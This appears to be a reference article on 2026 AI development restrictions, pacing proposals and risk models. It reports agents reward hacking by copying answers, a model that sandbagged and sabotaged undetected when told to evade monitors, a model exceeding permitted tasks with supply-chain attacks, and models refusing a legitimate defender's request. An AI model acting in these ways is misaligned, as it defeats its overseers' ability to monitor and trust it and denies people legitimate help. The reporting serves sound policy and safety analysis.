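Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to restrict internal use. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving its staff wide access to a model, Mythos Preview, to check that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. The model passed, but once staff were using it, Anthropic found problems in its safety processes. OpenAI now requires its Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. These checks come before a release decision but after training, and some of OpenAI's problems began during training.

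### OpenAI's slowdown

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

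OpenAI's investigation gave a specific reason to suspect reinforcement learning. It found a training run in which agents increasingly exploited weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, and sometimes received a reward for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task. More training of this kind could have made the behaviour more common.

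On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was the only case in which a threshold published in advance triggered a restriction. It may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause.

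The restrictions were partial. On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but still held back some smaller experiments. Anthropic believed its own safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

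Some of the new measures outlasted the pause. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing each task needs, so a fixed supply of chips can complete about 17 percent fewer tasks. The requirement works somewhat like a tax on risky activity, since it makes each run use more computing without prohibiting any.

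OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a few weeks later than planned. It at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government, and intended to widen access for defenders later.

The evidence for the safeguards is mixed. Astra refused more forbidden hacking requests than Sol and never attacked the surrounding security systems in the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

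But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes while it works, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to hide.

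Monitoring is supposed to catch misbehaviour that training failed to prevent. Astra did better on tests of behaviour but worse on monitoring, so some of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could be a fall in detection. This is less of a problem for the test modelled on Hugging Face, because an attempt to attack a security system is visible in the model's actions.

### Gates and throttles

The AI restrictions of 2026 were gates, meaning that each stopped one thing until it satisfied a condition and then let it through. A lockdown works more like a throttle, which adjusts the amount of an activity as danger changes. Less contact soon means fewer infections, which makes it possible to relax the rules. (This use of "gate" and "throttle" is original to this reference.)

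| Restriction | What set it off | How long it lasted | What changed before it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos-class models limited to selected defenders | Ability to find and exploit zero-days | 9 weeks | Anthropic built stronger safeguards |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | A reported way around its safeguards | 18 days | Anthropic blocked the technique |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 organisations | Ability that officials likened to Mythos | 13 days | Government experts tested the model further |
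| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models paused | The Hugging Face incident | 2 weeks | OpenAI secured its research systems |
| OpenAI's largest planned run held back | The incident and early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | OpenAI introduced new training requirements |
| Astra's release delayed | The incident and a possible Critical rating | A few weeks | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |

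None of these restrictions ended because measured capability had fallen. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating two days before releasing the model. In five of the six cases, protections improved while the restriction was in force. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, where the known change was that officials had learned more about the model. Further testing doesn't make a model safer, but it can justify ending a restriction if it shows that the model is safer than officials feared.

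OpenAI's training pause comes closest to a throttle, because a model does not improve while its training is on hold. But the pause reduced the danger that had prompted it only to the extent that engineers used the time to repair the models' weaknesses. If OpenAI had just switched off its computers for two weeks, the models would have returned to research systems with those weaknesses unchanged.

A gate also does not necessarily slow the growth of capabilities. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and a separate team needs two months to build safeguards for each one. Every release is delayed by two months, but releases are still four months apart, and the models improve as fast as before.

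If the team needs six months for each model and can work on only one at a time, the delays accumulate. The first model waits six months, the second eight and the third ten. Restrictions on release delay public access, but the company can still use the waiting models internally, including to develop the next ones. The gap between internal and public models grows with each generation, and so does the share of the danger that a release rule cannot address. A rule that limited training or the pace of development would work differently, and the later proposals for pacing reflect this.

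### Evidence on the size of the effect

Outside tests after Astra's release support OpenAI's decision to treat it as more dangerous than its predecessor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

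Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack, including planning it and recovering from setbacks. Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once.

There is less outside evidence about safeguards, and some of it is unfavourable. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra went beyond its permitted tasks. The tests also revealed gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's finding of no attempted attacks evidently does not hold in every setting.

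None of this shows how much the restrictions reduced risk. Goolsbee and Syverson could estimate the effect of lockdowns by comparing businesses on either side of a border. Nobody released a model like Mythos Preview without restrictions in April 2026, so the limited release can't be compared with an unrestricted one. Its partners found 10,000 flaws, but how much this helped depends on how many the software makers repaired before attackers could find them too.

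The withdrawal of Fable 5 comes closest to an experiment, because access stopped suddenly and returned less than three weeks later. Researchers could in principle compare the number of cyberattacks while the model was available and while it was withdrawn, but finding no difference would be weak evidence about the effects of a release without safeguards. The model had been public for only three days before the withdrawal, its classifiers already blocked most dangerous requests, and attackers could use other models.

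Some drawbacks are easier to observe. OpenAI's research slowed, and customers lost access to models they were paying for. Safeguards also blocked a legitimate user that was trying to defend itself. Forlini reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help while it was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models refused, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model instead.

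## Proposals to limit the speed of AI development

The restrictions of 2026 each held back particular models, mostly for a few weeks. A limit on speed would cover all of the industry's most advanced work, including models that companies use only internally. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a limit. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

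The signatories argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no technical or legal means of slowing the whole field. The signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible but did not ask for one yet. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, a signatory, added that developers should start designing the means for a slowdown voluntarily before the government gets involved.

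### Four options

About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offered four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. For all four, the group assumes that the US government sets the rule and that auditors with extensive access to the companies check compliance.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers, so none would be left for training. An auditor would only need to check that all chips were being used this way. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run models, and a company could stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready.

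Under the second option, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for research on stronger models. To close two loopholes, they would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders.

The safety share is harder to check, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Auditors would therefore mainly check that the company publishes the code and results. A company that did capability research with its safety share would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies would be reluctant to use their best methods in experiments they have to publish, which could make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 percent, allow exceptions for code that reveals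 how a model is built, and raise the share once the arrangement works.

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would need to know each model's age and be able to tell when a model is doing AI research. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

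The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, which the AI Futures Project considered the best rule if it could be made to work. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. In the project's example, the limit for each company is about 1 percent a month.

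The example concerns the transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. Regulation could lower that to around 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each incur a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent,

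which roughly matches the target. But companies that slow down to stay below the ceiling will need more than 18 months. If the transition took 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 60 percent, and holding the total to 40 percent would require a ceiling of about 0.57 percent. The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1 percent figure "enormously high", since US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

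A risk ceiling lets companies choose how to comply. A company could use safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing, or move quickly when it has strong evidence of safety. However, the ceiling depends entirely on the assessors' judgement, because a clean record would take decades to confirm such a low risk. Companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

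### Verified compute and a 15 percent cap

By November the AI Futures Project was putting most of its effort into compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes conditional pacing, which depends on something like a risk assessment or a capability threshold, from unconditional pacing, which applies the same limit throughout. He argues that nearly every rule of either kind requires auditors to know how a company uses its chips, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

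A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed such disclosures and a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent a takeover and would use the year to set up a more durable regime.

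In their sample disclosure, capability research, including customer data that feeds into training, takes 66 percent of the imaginary company's compute, while serving customers takes less than a fifth. The cap would leave research with less than a quarter of the chips it had before. It doesn't settle how the company should divide the rest of its compute between customers and safety research. Gan (2026) models that question separately in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

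The procedure is much like financial accounting. In the full version of the plan, published under the same title by Dean and Larsen (2026), a company logs every job on its chips, along with who started it and what data it used. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category, and an outside auditor verifies them.

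Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the cap allows.

A rule that only delays training runs is easier to check but less effective, because researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay and the next model benefits from all of them at once. Lifland calls this stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and adds that a rival could steal it. A cap on compute also slows the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

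The 15 percent cap resembles a constant moderate restriction in an epidemic. It needs no trigger, but it does not tighten when danger rises unless someone changes the number. In August the AI Futures Project had listed this as a weakness of fixed compute shares, because most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability. The project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

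### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of study would be very valuable with today's models, but that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

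Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In his essay of 30 November, he turned the proposal into an outline for US legislation. He still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but the outline includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

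Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes a proposal for a waiting period. A company that has developed a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. As worded, the proposal would still let the company test the model, study its safety or sell access to it in the meantime.

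Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It will also extend the delay to its next training run, now planned for January, if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A simple calculation, original to this reference, shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose that AI models do all AI research, that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the models doing it, and that capability would double every D months if companies could use new models at once. With a waiting period of L months, the models in use are always L months behind. If capability now doubles every T months, those models are only 2^(−L/T) times as capable as the newest one, and research slows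 by the same factor. So

T = D × 2^(L/T).

The table gives the new doubling time T for slow and fast self-improvement.

| Waiting period | If capability would double every 12 months | If capability would double every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 12.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 13.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 9 months | 17.2 months | 4.3 months |

A 60-day wait slows gradual progress by about a tenth but halves the speed of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its nine-month lag. It thinks the lag should appeal to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen, because if they are right, the rule would impose little burden.

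A law would have to specify when the waiting period begins. In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters. The hash proves which version the developer had on that date without revealing the model. Until the period ends, the developer could use that version internally only for safety tests. An auditor could lift this restriction early to deal with an emergency. The wait would initially be about 10 days and might later rise to 90, partly because some faults of more capable models take longer to appear.

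### What each rule depends on

The proposals differ in whether they respond to danger at all, and in how much a regulator has to see.

| Rule | What makes it stricter or looser | What a regulator must observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Nothing while it lasts | Whether all compute serves customers |
| Minimum compute shares | Capability scores, if the government uses them to adjust the shares | How each company uses its compute and whether it publishes its safety research |
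| Nine-month lag | The age of each model | When models finished training and which ones help with AI research |
| Risk ceiling | The estimated risk of a takeover | Almost everything about a company's models, security and plans |
| 15 percent cap | Nothing, unless someone revises it | The purpose of every job on every chip |
| Amodei's speed limit | A large gain in capability, then the passing of time | Capability tests, when the wait began and which models help with AI research |

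Only the risk ceiling depends on the level of danger, as an epidemic trigger depends on the number of infections, and it is the hardest to administer. The speed limit is closer to a fixed quarantine for travellers. A two-week quarantine works because most infections become apparent within that time, but nobody knows how long testers need to find a serious fault in a new model. Waiting also does not make a model safer, so if the tests find a fault, another rule has to keep the model out of use after the waiting period ends.

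A rule that responds to danger is better than a fixed one only if someone can measure the danger, which may explain why opinion within the AI Futures Project changed. In August the project called a risk ceiling the ideal regime, but by December Lifland preferred compute caps, at least for now, to rules that block models lacking adequate safeguards.

Caps and waiting periods can also be combined. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It rates a combination as best, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect as AI does more of the research.

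### Is the speed limit too weak?

The main criticism of Amodei's proposal is that it buys too little time. Two estimates appeared within days of his essay:

- Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For Anthropic's 14 days, the delays are about 2 and 4 weeks.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They find 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one.

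The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic's postponed training run adds even less. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

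According to BNN Bloomberg, Amodei replied that Anthropic may lengthen its waiting period and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Under his proposed law, an agency could also extend the wait. This is a good defence of the rule as a safety measure, since the wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. It doesn't answer the complaint about speed, because the critics' model of AI progress already includes AI that accelerates AI research. To address that complaint, the agency would have to extend the wait.

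Lifland calls the 14 days a useful experiment. His deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Does pacing help rivals?

The opposite objection is that any slowdown would let China catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at roughly 4 to 8 months, so a one-year delay would seem to erase that lead.

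The project replies that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so a slowdown in the US would slow China too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. If China were about to take the lead, the US could speed up again. American companies also cannot yet keep a foreign government from stealing their models, so winning the race might give them only a brief advantage. Security work during a slowdown could lengthen the US lead.

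Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America's more important advantage is in chips. He estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. If China used half of its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. He also points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months of work to safety failures, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall.

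The chip advantage would not quite offset a 15 percent cap, though. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which allows research about 1.9 times as fast. Suppose both companies use 66 percent of their compute for capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and only the American one then accepts the cap. It would have about 20 percent less compute for research than its rival, and by the same relationship its research would be around 11 percent slower. The two would be equal at a cap of about 19 percent. The American company would still start ahead, and its rival would have less to copy, so it might stay ahead for a while even under a 15 percent cap.

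The advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its companies' compute and the US could not, two possibilities that Parrack considers. Leakage to rivals therefore mainly limits how long one country can slow down, rather than ruling out a slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US can gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A national rule is defensible for people who think a year is enough, but those who, like Lifland, think it isn't need China's cooperation.

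### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have a more general reason for slowness, which applies even when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may benefit or harm society. The benefit or harm grows with scale. The firm gives the gains more weight relative to the harms than society does. Both the firm and the regulator learn more about the technology as it scales up and as time passes, since some side effects are slow to appear. The firm may know more than the regulator.

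An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level of the technology in each period. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap, and the penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive. The cap never falls, and it depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule:

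- No other system of limits, taxes or subsidies gives society a better guaranteed outcome across all the kinds of private information and preferences the firm might have.
- If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

The idea behind the first theorem is that the firm is too bold because it cares relatively little about the harms. If it goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the plan the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it must have learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint.

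The second theorem requires that the firm can move up to the cap without paying more on balance. A tax on infections, by contrast, puts a price on every risky act. The adaptive limit also avoids two problems with promises that a regulator must keep for years. The regulator may be tempted to break them as it learns more, and firms may distort their behaviour to influence the next rule.

Moving slowly is valuable in this model because the technology is irreversible, meaning its level never falls. A small example, original to this reference, separates the effect of irreversibility from the effect of learning. Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being good. At full scale, society gains 10 per period if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. In the first of two periods, society must choose a scale l, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). The table shows the expected total over both periods.

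| | The first-period scale is permanent | Society can withdraw the technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time alone reveals the truth before the second period | 6 − 2l, so the best scale is 0 | 6 + 2l, so the best scale is 1 |
| Only use reveals the truth, with probability l | 2 + 6l − 4l², so the best scale is ¾ | 2 + 6l, so the best scale is 1 |

In the top left case, society waits even though using the technology at full scale in the first period would bring an expected gain of 2, because society could not withdraw it if the news were bad. When society can withdraw the technology, it gains nothing by waiting. When society can learn the truth about the technology only by using it, it should use it at close to full scale, even if it cannot withdraw it later.

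Two earlier papers each study one kind of learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about the risk of misuse over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Joshua Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. This generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals harms sooner, and the case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

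Which paper applies depends on the activity. Gans's argument has some force for ordinary releases, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and public use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for self-improvement, where a faulty model may have shaped its successor before anyone notices. Amodei's waiting period fits this distinction fairly well. People can use and study the new model while the company holds back the use that is hardest to undo. A nine-month lag does the same for longer, but a cap on compute distinguishes between uses of a model only by whether they advance capability.

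Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their result to a technology that can change from bad to good while society waits, for instance because safety research succeeds or, in an epidemic, because a vaccine arrives. They assume that harms are at least as hard to fix at a larger scale as at a smaller one. The best rule is still an adaptive speed limit, but with caps that account for this extra benefit of waiting.

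The theorems concern a single firm, so they don't cover a rival that ignores the cap. They also don't determine how high the cap should be. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that AI was perhaps "still some distance from warranting any policy action". Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

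## Whether slowing AI lowers total risk or postpones it

The fifth premise of the argument for restrictions is that they lower total harm as well as postponing it. A restriction that only postpones harm burdens people for little benefit. In an epidemic, whether a restriction lowers total harm depends on how long it lasts and whether a vaccine arrives in the meantime. For AI, it depends mostly on how much protection people can build in the extra time, which nobody has measured.

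### What delay achieves in an epidemic

Slowing an epidemic relieves hospitals even if the same people eventually fall ill. In Duque and colleagues' simulations for Austin, further lockdowns hardly changed the number of deaths among patients who received care, but they kept hospitals from running out of critical care.

Slowing an epidemic can also reduce the number of people who ever catch the disease. In the SIR model with a basic reproduction number of 2.5, an unrestrained epidemic infects about 89 percent of people, although herd immunity requires only 60 percent to be immune. Epidemiologists call the difference "overshoot".

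Suppose a government holds the basic reproduction number at 1.5 until the epidemic dies out. The SIR equations then imply that about 58 percent of people catch the disease. When contacts return to normal, the reproduction number is only 1.04, and a later outbreak would bring the total to about 62 percent. In a city of ten million with a fatality rate of 1 percent, the restriction prevents about 27,000 deaths rather than only delaying them, even without a vaccine.

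A stricter restriction can achieve less if it ends too soon. If a lockdown stops the spread in the first weeks and then ends, about 89 percent of people still catch the disease. If the government reopens when 40 percent have had the disease and few are infectious, about 75 percent catch it in total. Voluntary caution prevents some of the infections beyond the herd immunity threshold, which is probably why Bognanni and colleagues found so little benefit from lockdowns when no vaccine ever comes.

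The early, strict lockdown becomes much more useful when a vaccine is on the way, because the infections it postpones may never happen. Elderly people in Britain who avoided Covid-19 from March 2020 could start getting vaccinated that December.

### What extra time could do for AI

The closest AI counterpart to hospital capacity is the capacity to repair software. Suppose, for illustration, that AI models find 10,000 serious flaws and the makers of the software can fix 1,000 a month. If the models find the flaws over five months, the backlog reaches 5,000 and takes another five months to clear, and the average flaw stays open for two and a half months. If they find the same 10,000 over ten months, there is no backlog, and attackers have far fewer opportunities. This benefit applies to harms that arrive one after another, but not to a single irreversible loss of control over AI.

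Epidemic overshoot has no real counterpart in AI. An epidemic ends because it runs out of susceptible people, whereas an AI model doesn't become less dangerous by doing harm, except through what people learn from that harm. Developers can overshoot in a looser sense if they are already training the next model when tests reveal a serious fault in the last one. Slower development would give them more time to react.

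Safety research takes the place of the vaccine in this analogy. Lockdowns didn't take laboratories away from vaccine researchers, but AI safety research competes with other uses for the same chips, and some of it requires the advanced models that a slowdown would delay. A vaccine trial also gives a fairly clear answer within months, while no comparable trial can establish whether a method that controls today's models will control much more capable ones.

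### Time at each level and the risk of each advance

Whether delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on where the risk comes from. State hazard accrues for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because each month gives it more opportunities to cause a disaster. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, however fast or slow the advance. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The total is

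H = sum of (time at each capability level × state hazard at that level) + sum of step hazards,

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose a developer makes three advances in two years. Each has a step hazard of 0.1, and the models in use have a state hazard of 0.1 a year. Over the two years, state hazard adds up to 0.2 and step hazard to 0.3, so total hazard H is 0.5 and the chance of a catastrophe is 39 percent. At half speed, the same advances take four years. Total state hazard doubles to 0.4, step hazard stays at 0.3, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 50 percent.

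So slowing down increases the risk unless people use the time well. To break even, the extra two years must produce enough protection to bring 0.7 back down to 0.5, which means cutting all hazards by 29 percent. In general, if state hazard totals a and step hazard totals b at full speed, taking m times as long pays off only if it cuts hazards by more than

(m − 1)a / (ma + b).

If all the hazard is step hazard, a is zero and any useful safety research makes delay worthwhile.

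This calculation assumes that the danger ends with the last advance. If the final model instead stays in use with a state hazard of 0.2 a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years is 88 percent at full speed and 85 percent at half speed. The chance is lower at half speed because the developer spends less of the decade with the most dangerous model. But if the hazard never falls, a catastrophe eventually happens at either speed, and slowing down only postpones it.

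Delaying superintelligent AI also prolongs exposure to other disasters that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a one-time risk. He guesses that it would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year. By these estimates, delay would increase total risk only if all the other dangers together, including engineered viruses and war, added more than one point a year.

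### Why a ceiling needs safety knowledge

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes protection depend on how a company uses its compute. His model covers the transition in the AI Futures Project's example, from fully automated coding, where capability F is 0, to AI that outperforms top experts, where F is 1. A company divides its compute K between research on stronger models (share x), safety research (share s) and customers. Gan's three main equations are

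dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

dS/dt = aσ(F)y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]e^(−S).

In the first equation, capability grows faster when the company gives more compute to capability research and when its models are better researchers, which raises φ. In his numerical scenario, ε is one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. In the second equation, S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with the safety share at a rate that depends on a, the unknown productivity of safety research. The third equation gives the hazard per month, where h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and adding about 0.69 to S halves them.

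A regulator in this model promises to cap the monthly hazard. It also promises that each level of capability will arrive at most a year later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Gan proves that the regulator cannot always keep both promises.

1. The last model must be under the ceiling. Its state hazard without any protection is 2.82 a month in the scenario, and the ceiling is 0.0492, about 57 times lower. The company therefore needs safety knowledge of at least ln 57, or about 4.05.
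2. Knowledge grows at a limited rate. Even with all compute in safety research, the company gains at most 0.236 a month, because returns diminish: moving from the usual 5 percent of compute to 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.
3. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months, whatever the company does with the rest of its time.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can keep both promises.

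A regulator who cannot rule out that safety research will be very unproductive therefore cannot guarantee any strict ceiling together with a deadline. The proof relies on the assumption that safety knowledge is the only protection. If a company could meet the ceiling by using a dangerous AI model less or giving it less access, the company would need less safety knowledge. Gan's model leaves out this possibility, although developers already restrict internal use.

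### Learn first, then develop

The policy Gan studies most closely is "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't change its models. Then it follows its original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety.

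The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, a limit Gan calls the productivity bound. The policy's chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent at that bound and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent in the main scenario and would be higher if safety research were only as productive as the bound. It is unknown whether any policy can keep both promises if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level.

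Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of its total value over five years. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of learning is enough. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and a risk of 8 percent remains.

Learning first works well only if early lessons still apply to later models. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the policy requires safety research to be 7 percent more productive than the scenario assumes. The company also has to limit capability research to an eighth of its compute, even though far more is available. If it went back to its usual half, it would develop capabilities much faster than planned.

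Gan also derives what a month of waiting is worth. Let m be the monthly growth in safety knowledge during a pause, A the total hazard still ahead and w the hazard of standing still. A short pause lowers total hazard by

mA − w

per month. At the start of the scenario A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month at the usual rate of learning saves about 0.117. By month 16 a pause increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

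This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable later, when models are more useful for safety research. Gan tests that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time for a year's pause then moves from the start to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27. A regulator who waits too long loses much more than that, so an early pause seems the safer choice.

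### Fixed compute shares and ceilings

Rules that fix how a company uses its compute determine when each level of capability arrives, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, and the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. If safety research is half as productive as expected, Gan's simulated ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months.

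The table shows how much each rule changes the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points, from the 75 percent risk at full speed. Every rule causes a year's delay except the minimum safety share, which takes compute only from customers and causes no delay.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
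| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
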